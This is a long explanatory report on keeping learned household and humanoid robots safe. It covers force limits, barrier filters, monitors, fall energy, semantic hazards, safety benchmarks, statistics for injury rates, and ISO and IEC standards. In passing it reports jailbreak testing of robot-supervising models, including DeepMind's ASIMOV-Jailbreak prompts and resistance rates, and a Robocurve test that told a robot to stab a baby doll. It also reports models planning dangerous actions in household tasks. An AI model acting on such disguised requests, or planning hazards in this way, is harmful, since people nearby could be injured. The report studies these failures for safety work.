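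The model describes only the impact and assumes that no motor keeps pushing. If the policy keeps driving the arm forward, the force can keep rising, so the robot also needs a limit on motor force or a stop triggered by contact. Some humanoids may depend heavily on such limits. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lawsuit against Figure AI alleges its robots can hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Motors too weak to produce that much force would not need a circuit to prevent it.

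### Whose pain set the limits

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy people and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Their results are a main basis for the limits in ISO/TS 15066. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, the participants were aged 18 to 66 and 40 of them were metal workers. The study therefore included no children, and its results are a poor guide for an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones.

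Even for adults, the limits are uncertain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of them preliminary because they come from unverified data in the literature. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits but became unbearable only above them, and very few participants had even minor bruises. So an adult may feel pain from a contact within the limits but will probably not be injured. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts rather than slow pressure, but its 37 participants were all aged 19 to 32.

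Designers can't adapt the formula to a child just by entering a child's lower mass. If the toddler's head weighs 3 kg and everything else stays the same, the permitted speed rises from 0.15 to 0.17 m/s, because a lighter head moves away more easily. That speed would be safe for a child only if a child's face could take as much force as an adult's, and the Mainz study gives no reason to think it can. Until there are force limits for children, makers should keep the arms well below the adult speed or away from children entirely.

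The limits are also based on blunt contact. Zanella and colleagues explain that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, and that the listed forces are usually based on an area of no more than 1 cm². If a knife tip touches the skin over 1 mm², the limit of 0.15 m/s falls to 1.5 millimetres per second. A robot that slow would not be useful, so force limits cannot make a loose knife safe.

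### Filters that correct the policy's commands

A stop interrupts the whole task, even if a small change of direction would have been enough. A safety filter instead takes each command from the policy and makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within its limits. If the command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command *u* only if

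$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is how fast the margin changes under that command, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the condition lets it shrink, and when *h* is zero, it may not shrink at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and every command meets the condition, it never leaves the safe states.

For example, the designer might define *h* as the distance from the base to a cabinet minus 0.4 m, and set *γ* to 1 per second. At 1.4 m from the cabinet, the margin is 1.0 m and the base may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.9 m it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.4 m it has to stop. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s at 0.9 m, the filter cuts this to 0.5 m/s. A real filter must also account for braking distance, because a 60 kg base can't change speed instantly.

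People are harder to avoid than cabinets because they move. If someone 1.4 m away walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks faster than the condition allows even when the base stands still, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s. If a wall blocks its retreat, no available command meets the condition, and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

Other filters limit energy instead of distance. A virtual energy tank gives the controller a fixed budget of energy to put into the motors. Once the budget runs out, the policy can't make the robot speed up or push harder. The tank needs no camera. But Zanella and colleagues warn that a large budget allows dangerous bursts, and they say designers should also limit how quickly the robot releases the energy.

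### Recent tests on learned policies

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a barrier filter to π0.5, the policy the kitchen robot is modelled on. The filter builds its barrier function from live sensor data. It covers the whole arm and treats any object in the gripper as part of the arm, so it is also meant to keep the handle of a held pan from hitting things. It uses fine detail around the task and coarser detail elsewhere so that it can keep up with the robot.

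On SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of tasks with obstacles, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. The filtered policy also completed more tasks there than π0.5 alone. The researchers then ran the filter on a physical Franka arm among moving obstacles and people who got in its way.

This is a large improvement, and it required no retraining of the policy. But the robot still collided in 8.8% of cases, or about one in 11. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the robot perceives obstacles correctly and moves as the model predicts. A family that has the robot clear the table once a day wouldn't accept a collision about every 11 days, so this filter could not be the only protection.

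Filters also differ in how independent they are of the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to locate obstacles. That model was too slow to run continuously, so it ran only once, at the start of the task, and the filter couldn't track moving obstacles. The researchers found that a few attention heads in the policy's own network reliably locate the object the policy is about to approach. Their filter treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle and follows these obstacles with a fast tracker.

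This saves time, but it makes the filter depend on the policy. Suppose the policy mistakes the toddler's hand for a cup and reaches for it. The attention heads would mark the hand as the target, and the filter would leave it off the list of obstacles. The filter can keep the arm from knocking over a vase on the way to the right cup, but it would fail when the policy is wrong about the target.

### Monitors that switch to a simpler controller

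Another option, called a Simplex architecture, is to let the policy work freely until something looks wrong, then give control to a simpler program that engineers can analyse. This backup controller only has to bring the robot to a safe state, not finish a task such as clearing the table.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still succeed. In the kitchen, the monitor could check the distance to the nearest person every 20 milliseconds and switch if, by the next check, the robot might be too close to stop in time. The backup would then brake the base and hold the gripper closed. If the robot was carrying a hot pot, the backup would also have to keep the arm level and perhaps lower the pot onto the table. Each extra task makes the backup more complicated and harder to analyse.

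After a switch, the policy should not take over again as soon as the person steps back, because it could drive straight at them. Someone who can see the robot should have to confirm the restart, as they should after a snag stops it.

Companies are now selling parts of such systems. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it work. Nvidia's Amit Goel says that the safety component has to exchange information frequently, and in more detail, with the component that runs the task. This can prevent needless stops. But if the policy mistakes a knife for a spoon and the safety system relies on that label, it will make the same mistake. Philadelphia-based Fort Robotics also uses sensors mounted around the workspace. These can cover places the robot's own cameras miss, but few families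 will want them installed in their kitchens.

Each kind of protection depends on different information about the room:

| Protection | What the system has to sense | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlock | Whether the gate is closed | A gap, or someone climbing over |
| Weak motors | Nothing | A sharp or hot object in the gripper |
| Contact-speed limit | Joint and wheel speeds | A sharp object, or a person more fragile than the limits assume |
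| Separation distance | Where every nearby person is | Someone hidden, or running |
| Barrier filter | Where every obstacle is, and how the robot is moving | A missed obstacle, or no safe command left |
| Monitor with a backup controller | Whether the backup can still stop the robot safely | Late detection, or a backup unsuited to the task |

The protections that need the least information also restrict the robot most. A reasonable design for the kitchen robot would combine weak motors and a fixed speed limit, which work even when every camera fails, with a filter that prevents most of the remaining contacts.

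### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Most of these protections end by stopping the robot, and many cut its power if all else fails. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Neura Robotics' humanoid, 4NE1, weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), according to Mint. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases up to

$$80 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 700 \text{ joules}$$

or more than 20 times the kinetic energy of the kitchen robot at full speed. Even a humanoid that was standing still could therefore badly hurt someone if an emergency stop cut its power.

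The alternative is to stop the arms and leave the legs balancing. The balance controller then becomes a safety function, together with its sensors, motors and battery. If that controller is learned, the robot relies on a learned policy to stop safely.

Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Journal that 4NE1 will try to recover its balance if a part such as a knee joint stops responding, and will collapse straight down onto itself if it can't. This should endanger fewer people than toppling over, since a falling robot 1.7 m tall could hit anyone within about that distance, but it would not protect a toddler sitting at the robot's feet. The robot may also need working motors to fold in a controlled way, so Neura would have to show what happens when the battery fails completely.

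Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says, "It will not fall." That is probably true on a flat warehouse floor, but at home a child could hang from one of the robot's arms. If the kitchen robot's weight is centred 0.25 m from the edge of its wheels and its gripper reaches 0.8 m beyond them, about 19 kg on the gripper, the weight of many five-year-olds, is enough to tip it over.

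A lighter robot releases proportionally less energy when it falls, but a 30 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.8 m would still release about 235 joules, so low weight alone doesn't solve the problem. Robots from Brad Porter's company, Cobot, have wheels, move at walking speed and grip weakly, which limits the energy whether they fall, drive or squeeze. An ISO panel expects to publish a standard on humanoid stability by mid-2028.

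### Dangers that pass every force and distance limit

Suppose the kitchen robot puts a knife on a low counter. Nobody is within 1.4 m, the base is still, and the arm moves at 0.1 m/s. The filter detects no obstacle in the way, nothing triggers the monitor to switch, and every safety circuit works. An hour later the toddler picks up the knife. All the protections worked as intended, but they limit how the robot moves and don't address hazards it leaves behind.

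Other semantic hazards get through in the same way:

| What the robot does | Why the limits allow it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over bleach when someone asks for "the bottle" | The arm is slow and touches nobody | The person drinks it |
| Puts a power bank on a hot stove | No person is nearby | The battery catches fire |
| Leaves a hot pot at the edge of the table | The robot has already moved away | The toddler pulls it down |
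| Stops in the doorway | Standing still is always within the limits | The older adult can't get out |
| Throws a wallet in the bin | The wallet isn't an obstacle | The family loses it |

A designer could add rules against some of these dangers to a filter, for example that the robot must never release a knife below a height of 1.2 m. The mathematics would work, but the filter would have to recognise the knife, which brings back the perception problem. Someone would also have to think of each rule in advance.

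Simpler sensors can handle a few cases. A temperature sensor in the gripper can detect a hot pot without object recognition, and a separate circuit could keep the gripper closed until the pot is over a heatproof mat. No equally simple sensor detects sharpness, since a table knife and a steak knife are both cold steel and weigh about the same.

The maker could instead change the job so that an adult puts the knives away and loads the rest into a closed box, which the robot carries to the sink. This removes much of the reason for buying the robot, but it takes the knives out of the policy's control. A maker that wants the robot to pick up loose knives has to rely on the policy, or on another model, to recognise them and put them somewhere safe.

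## What do tests of learned robots show, and how much testing is enough?

A maker that relies on a learned policy to put knives somewhere safe needs evidence that the policy will do it. Some published tests measure whether a model recognises a danger in a text or an image, others whether it can plan a task without creating a danger, and a few whether a physical robot then moves safely. A model can be good at recognising dangers but still plan tasks that create them. A family would most want to know how often the robot will hurt someone, and none of these tests measures that.

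### Recognising a danger

Google DeepMind has built a series of such tests called ASIMOV. In the first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model judged whether it was desirable to carry out a given instruction in a given scene. The researchers compared its answers with people's. In some runs, they gave the model a "constitution", a written set of rules for robots.

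*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases the next version on real injuries recorded in NEISS, the American system for tracking emergency department injuries. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The leading models of September 2025 chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting whether an action would raise or lower the risk, with a top score of 74%.

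Gemini 2.5 Pro also had trouble finding the last moment in each video when a robot could have prevented the injury. Its answers were off by about 0.75 s on average. At full speed, the kitchen robot travels 0.75 m in that time, more than twice its stopping distance.

The newest result is from November 2026, when DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises DeepMind's latest robots, resisted 99.5% of them, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). DeepMind's previous model for this job, released in July, resisted 82%. Both figures come from DeepMind, and nobody outside the company has verified them. If the test had 400 prompts, 99.5% would mean two failures, and the true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1.6%.

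Families rarely try to trick their robots, but a harmless-sounding instruction can still be dangerous in some situations. When a parent tells a robot to "put the knife down", the danger depends on where their toddler is standing.

### Planning a task without creating a danger

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduce DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks, with almost exactly this case in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Someone tells the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table completes the task but leaves it within the child's reach, while a safe plan is to put it in a drawer and close the drawer.

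Each task has a formal description of the room, the available actions and the goal. The description also specifies which actions are dangerous and when, but the researchers hide that part from the model. A program runs the model's plan step by step and checks whether it reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger. The same plan therefore always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when another language model scores it.

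Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but it produced dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5 did best on safety, but almost one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous.

The researchers also found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to a simple product:

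$$S \approx F \times SI$$

*F* is the share of tasks for which the model finds a workable plan, and *SI* is the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. For the smallest Llama model tested, *F* was 0.5% and *SI* was 41.4%, so *S*, the share of tasks completed safely, was about 0.2%. For a model more than 100 times larger, *F* was 52.5% and *SI* was 52.0%, so *S* was about 27%. The larger model completed over 100 times as many tasks safely, but almost all of that gain came from better planning. A maker who reports only *S* can therefore show rapid progress with a model that is only slightly better at avoiding danger.

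*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested both recognition of danger and safe planning. For recognition, a model judged 1,000 single actions, half of them dangerous. For planning, it had to complete 243 household tasks, such as microwaving a slice of potato when there is a metal spoon in the microwave. The average scene had 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A text-based simulator checked for hazards before each step and again at the end.

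| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Safe actions accepted | Tasks completed safely, no safety advice | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The last column overstates performance, because the best prompts included safety guidelines that summarised the hazards in the test. A family can't give its robot a list of everything that will go wrong in its kitchen, so the column without advice is closer to ordinary use.

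Part of the gap between recognition and planning is arithmetic. A model that handles each hazard correctly 99.2% of the time would get through 12 of them without a mistake in only

$$0.992^{12} \approx 0.91$$

or 91% of tasks. With its best prompt, Gemini 3 Pro avoided every hazard in 84.8%. By this rough estimate, more than half of its shortfall comes from having 12 chances to make a mistake, and the rest from failing to use what it knows while planning.

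The hazards also vary in severity. Leaving a cupboard open and leaving the stove on both count against a model. In 62% of Gemini's unsafe runs, the problem was how it left the kitchen at the end, so its score of 78.2% doesn't mean that the other 21.8% of tasks would have injured someone.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well score higher. The scores are less useful for judging a robot on sale in late 2026 than for showing that recognition and planning need separate tests.

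### Moving safely on a physical robot

Fewer tests use a real robot. Kim and colleagues report a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects, and warn against treating task success as evidence of safety.

According to Infobae, recent figures from DeepMind show that a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets at two Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success. If that rate is per bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would fail about 20 times. A worker would have to come within the robot's reach to fix any failure it couldn't correct by itself.

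DeepMind also says that safe task completion rose by 43% with people nearby and by 33% with obstacles nearby. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting values, because a 43% rise could be from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports as a success that the July model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. This is also a warning, because the driverless forklift in Washington State had the same restart rule. That forklift would pass a test that checks only whether the robot stops and waits for the sensors to clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a buyer should not treat it as an independent protection.

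Test conditions can also change the results greatly. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold 27% of the time, and 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. In one test, the researchers told the robot to stab the object that wasn't bread, a baby doll. This is a second-hand account, and the 27% is hard to interpret without a definition of the threshold. But if blurring does have such a large effect, a steamy kitchen is a much harder test than a dry laboratory.

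DeepMind has started testing how the parts of a robot work together. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. The announcement gives no ASIMOV-Agentic scores.

### Why a test score is not an injury rate

The expected number of injuries depends on how often people and robots get into dangerous situations, how often the robot handles those situations badly, and how often bad handling hurts someone. A benchmark measures only how often the robot handles the situations badly.

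Take two groups of 10,000 homes whose kitchen robots all score 95% on a test involving knives and toddlers. In the first group, the situation arises once a day in each home, and in the second, once a year. If one mistake in 100 causes an injury, the first group has

$$10{,}000 \times 365 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}825$$

injuries a year, and the second has five. The numbers are invented, but the score is the same in both groups.

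He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, express this more generally. They define residual risk as

$$\text{residual risk} = E_{P(x)}\,[f(x)]$$

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if scenario *x* ends unsafely and 0 if it doesn't, and *P*(*x*) is how often that scenario occurs with this robot in its real surroundings. A benchmark also averages *f*(*x*), but over scenarios that its designers chose. Every DESPITE task contains a danger. Farag and colleagues picked their 1,000 actions for variety from more than 730,000, and Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the hospital reports so that common injuries wouldn't dominate. These are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but they make the average useless as a rate.

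Testing in simulation adds another source of error. In CAPSafe, the model receives a perfect description of every object, so the test leaves out perception errors such as overlooking a child or mistaking a knife for a spoon. He et al. warn that simulated tests can understate the risk because the simulated robot and surroundings differ from the real ones.

### What zero injuries in T hours can prove

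A maker can avoid both problems by running real robots in real homes and counting injuries. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of having none in *T* hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If nobody has been hurt, the true rate could be zero, or it could be higher and the maker has been lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

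$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

To show with 95% confidence that its robots cause less than one injury in a million hours, a maker needs 3 million hours of operation without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 8 hours a day, collects 8,000 hours a day and would take 375 days to reach that total.

Existing fleets are a long way from this. Even if nobody was hurt in the 65,000 hours that Agility claims for Digit, the record would rule out only rates above about one injury in 22,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 kitchen robots running 300 hours a year each would injure about 140 people a year.

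The test is also hard to pass. A robot that injures someone once in 3 million hours is three times safer than the target, yet it has only a 37% chance of finishing the 3 million hours without an injury. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one injury in 28 million hours. The trial can continue after one injury, but the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days.

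### How an update or a new home breaks the rule

The formula treats every hour as a test of the same robot. If the maker installs a new policy every 30 days, each version runs for only 240,000 hours in a fleet of 1,000, enough to show a rate below one injury in 80,000 hours. Collecting 3 million hours in 30 days would take 12,500 robots, all running a policy not yet shown to be safe. Adding together the hours from different versions would be valid only if no update had made the robot more dangerous, which the maker still has to find out.

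The homes in the trial must also resemble later customers' homes. If one home in ten has a toddler, 3 million hours include only 300,000 in homes with toddlers. That is too few to rule out an injury rate in those homes of one per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target. The same fleet would need more than ten years to collect 3 million hours in such homes.

More hours of testing in the same homes can't reveal a danger that arises only in other homes. Suppose one kitchen in 1,000 has a layout that makes the robot dangerous, such as a doorway hidden behind the fridge. A trial in 1,000 randomly chosen kitchens has a 37% chance of including none of them, however long it lasts.

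Families may also fail to report injuries. If the maker hears about only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*T*. The assumption of 8 hours a day suits a warehouse better than a home. At 300 hours a year each, 1,000 kitchen robots would need ten years to reach 3 million hours.

### Rare-event simulation and near misses

Most hours of ordinary running contain nothing dangerous, so a simulator can save time by producing dangerous situations far more often than they occur in life. The analyst then corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

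$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

*P* is how often a situation occurs in real homes and *Q* is how often the simulator produces it. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

For example, a toddler might step in front of the kitchen robot once in 10,000 table clearings. The simulator could make it happen in every run. If the robot hits the child in 20 of 10,000 runs, the estimated risk from this situation is

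$$\frac{20}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{2}{10 \text{ million}}$$

per clearing. A simulator that produced toddlers at their natural rate would need about 100 million runs to record 20 collisions.

The method saves computing time but still requires knowledge of real homes. If toddlers actually step in front of the robot once in 1,000 clearings, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The estimate is also wrong if the simulated child is easier to detect than a real one, and it leaves out any danger the simulator can't represent. A maker can use recordings from homes to check how often toddlers step in front of the robot and how easy they are to detect, but a missing danger is harder to notice.

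Near misses provide evidence from real use much sooner than injuries do. If one unplanned contact in 500 injured someone, a target of one injury in a million hours would allow one unplanned contact in 2,000 hours. A fleet could then show that it meets the target by running for 6,000 hours without any unplanned contact, and 1,000 robots would log those hours in less than a day.

That calculation depends on the figure of one in 500. Estimating it requires injury records, and a new kind of robot has few. An update could also change the figure. For instance, if the robot starts carrying knives, contacts may become rarer but much more harmful. And some injuries happen without any preceding contact, as when the robot leaves a knife on a low counter. Near misses are therefore better for detecting that a robot has become more dangerous than for proving that it is safe enough.

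### Using evidence the maker already has

When a new policy replaces an old one, the old record still has some value. One way to use it is to count a fraction *w* of the old hours *T*<sub>0</sub>, so that with no injuries the upper bound becomes

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T + w\,T_0}$$

If the old version has run 2 million clean hours and each counts as half an hour (*w* = 0.5), the new version needs 2 million hours instead of 3 million. A statistician can justify this formula, but the value of *w* is a judgement. A value near 1 might be reasonable for a fix to the robot's voice. For a policy retrained from scratch, the cautious value is 0, but the maker has an incentive to choose a higher one.

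A better approach is to test the policy and its independent protections separately. If the policy creates a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and the protective stop fails at most once in 1,000 such situations, the robot would cause at most one harmful event in a million hours. By the same rule of three, the maker could support the first claim with 3,000 hours in which the policy creates no dangerous situation, and the second with 3,000 staged emergencies, using a child-sized dummy, in which the stop never fails. Ten robots running 8 hours a day would complete the 3,000 hours in 38 days. Each claim would have 95% confidence, so the two together would have at least 90%.

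This cuts the running time by a factor of 1,000, which is a strong argument for protections that don't rely on the policy. After an update, the maker would have to repeat the 38 days but could keep the evidence for the stop, as long as the stop's hardware and software hadn't changed. The calculation fails if the policy and the stop share a weakness, such as a camera that steam can fog. The staged emergencies also have to resemble the ones the policy would cause. A protective stop doesn't help with semantic hazards.

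### Releasing robots in stages

A maker can also start with a few robots and add more as the evidence grows. The kitchen robot might first run with an engineer beside it, then in homes without children, then in homes with toddlers, where it would not be allowed to carry anything sharp or hot. A fault that appears when the robot is in 50 homes can hurt far fewer people than if it appears when the robot is in 10,000.

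But a clean early stage says less about the next one than it seems to. If the robots have run *T* hours without an injury, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*T*. If the next stage lasts *k* times as long, the expected number of injuries could be as high as

$$\frac{3}{T} \times kT = 3k$$

A maker that has no injuries in one stage and then runs ten times as many hours in the next therefore can't rule out 30 injuries in that next stage. If it only doubles the hours, it can't rule out six. These numbers are the same however long the first stage is, so lengthening it doesn't help unless the maker also increases the hours by a smaller multiple or has other evidence.

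The number of injuries also depends on how quickly the maker reacts. If it can stop every robot within an hour of the first serious injury, it may prevent later ones. How well staged release works therefore depends on the maker's reporting and its willingness to halt a product people have already paid for. The maker should set the conditions for expanding and stopping the release before the first robot leaves the factory, when it is under less pressure to explain an injury away.

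Each stage also has to resemble the next. Testing in homes without children can reveal a weak gripper or a faulty brake, but not how the robot reacts when a toddler grabs its arm.

### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues think that makers should aim for more than a good test record but less than a proof that nothing can go wrong. A proof covering every possible scenario works for simple systems. For a household robot with a large model, it would take an impractical amount of computing or force the robot to be extremely cautious. Ordinary testing is feasible but offers no guarantee. They propose "provable probabilistic safety", which means proving that the residual risk is below a stated threshold *θ*:

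$$E_{P(x)}\,[f(x)] < \theta$$

The maker would then improve the robot, prove a lower threshold and repeat. Some scenarios could still end badly, as long as together they were rare enough.

The proof needs a model of the robot's surroundings. He and colleagues divide these into conditions that don't depend on the robot, such as the weather, and behaviour that does, such as people reacting to it. They suggest modelling the conditions by how often each occurs, and assuming reasonable worst cases for the behaviour. In a kitchen, this might mean assuming that the toddler always moves towards the gripper, though no faster than a toddler can. This avoids having to predict what the child will do, but it may make a useful robot look unacceptable.

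He and colleagues cite thresholds from other fields, including one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. If the kitchen robot moved 20 items a day, the second threshold would allow one unsafe event every 500 days in each home, or 20 a day across 10,000 homes. That rate might be acceptable for dropped spoons but not for scalds. Test hours alone can't show that a robot meets the aircraft threshold, since 1,000 robots running 8 hours a day would need more than 1,000 years to provide enough evidence.

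The proposal is useful because it requires makers to state a number and the conditions under which it holds. Its main weakness is *P*(*x*), because nobody knows how often toddlers crawl under tables while a robot is clearing them, and a valid proof based on the wrong frequency can still give the wrong risk. Updating the policy also changes the distribution, so the maker has to redo at least part of the proof. The simple version of *f*(*x*) counts a bruise and a death equally, although the formula allows other values.

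Someone also has to choose *θ*, which can't be derived mathematically. He and colleagues describe a crash rate for driverless cars as potentially acceptable because half of the respondents in a survey would accept it, though the other half presumably would not.

### What self-driving cars can and can't teach

Driverless cars are the closest comparison, because they also use learned models near people who never agreed to take part in a test. Evidence about rare harm builds up slowly. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than 1.2 per 100 million. Crashes that only injure people are far more common, so researchers can compare a fleet with human drivers on those much sooner.

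He and colleagues note that road tests of autonomous vehicles have produced hundreds of reported crashes. Like any injury count, that number must be divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to give a rate. Car companies can calculate this rate because cars record their mileage and crashes on public roads are hard to hide.

A kitchen robot has no such baseline. Nobody records how many hours people spend clearing tables, so the rate at which they cut or scald someone while doing it is unknown. Every kitchen is also arranged differently, whereas roads have lanes, signs and rules that most drivers follow. A car should never touch a pedestrian, but a robot that hands over a plate has to come within reach of a person many times a day. This makes a dangerous mistake in a kitchen much harder to define than a crash on the road.

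One robotaxi accident, described by Yang and colleagues, applies more directly to the kitchen robot. The car's perception software misjudged the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Pulling over is normally safe, and many uneventful miles would have given little warning that it could be wrong. The kitchen robot could make the same mistake if the toddler's sleeve caught in its gripper and it backed away from the contact, as its developers intended, pulling the child with it. A maker can test that case with a dummy in an afternoon, but only if someone has thought of it.

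## What do standards and laws require before a robot is sold or used?

A company that wants to sell the kitchen robot in the European Union must meet the law's safety requirements, but it can usually choose which technical standards to follow. A standard is a document in which a committee of specialists sets out an agreed way to make or test a product. If the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method does not get that presumption and has to prove that its machine meets those requirements.

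### Which standard covers which robot

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the main robot standards. Which standard applies depends on the type of machine and where it works, not on how its controller was developed. A programmed arm and an arm that runs a learned policy therefore fall under the same standard if they do the same job in the same factory.

| Standard | Robots and places | Latest known status | Learned behaviour |
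|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Published February 2025 | No test for learned policies among the main changes |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft, June 2026; expected in 2028 | Scope doesn't mention it |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots in such workplaces | Working draft, June 2026 | Scope doesn't mention it |
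| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft awaiting approval, June 2026 | Draft has a clause on autonomous decisions |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots used indoors | Committee draft for vote, mid-2026 | Scope doesn't mention it |

The rules for factories are the most developed. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the old edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d for safety-related control functions in general. The new Part 2 gives each function its own default, such as level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also adds a "normal stop", used for example at the end of a shift, which should halt the machine without dropping its load.

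These rules suit a factory arm with a learned policy, because a well-made protective stop works whatever movement the policy commands. Neither Umbreit nor The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) mentions, among the changes, a test of how often the policy commands a dangerous movement.

According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft standard for balancing robots excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. The draft may therefore stop applying to a warehouse humanoid whenever a person takes over its steering by remote control, even though the robot can still fall on someone. The draft also excludes homes, and a planned second part will cover how companies fit such robots into a workplace. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being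 Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. It says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

The kitchen robot would probably fall under both home standards: ISO 13482 because it is a personal service robot, and IEC 63682 because it is a battery-operated appliance for indoor use, which is the scope given in DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). The first edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), applies until the second comes out, and it includes pets and property where appropriate. The scope of the draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), concentrates on human safety and doesn't repeat that point, so the cat asleep against the wheels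 may lose some protection.

A buyer could also mistake a performance test for a safety test. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) expressly excludes safety. It covers wheeled indoor robots up to 1.75 m tall that travel at up to 1.5 m/s, which would include the kitchen robot if it isn't too tall or wide.

Some newer documents deal with machine learning more directly. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, a working draft in April 2026, sets requirements for data quality, security and privacy. In the HazardArena experiments, policies trained only on safe tasks still completed dangerous ones, so good data should help but may not be enough. IBF Solutions points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety functions. It describes risk factors and available methods, which is useful to engineers but doesn't give buyers a pass-fail standard.

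### A missing test for life with a robot

Several specialists think robot standards neglect the people around the machine. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and called for a new standard. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather) lists untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

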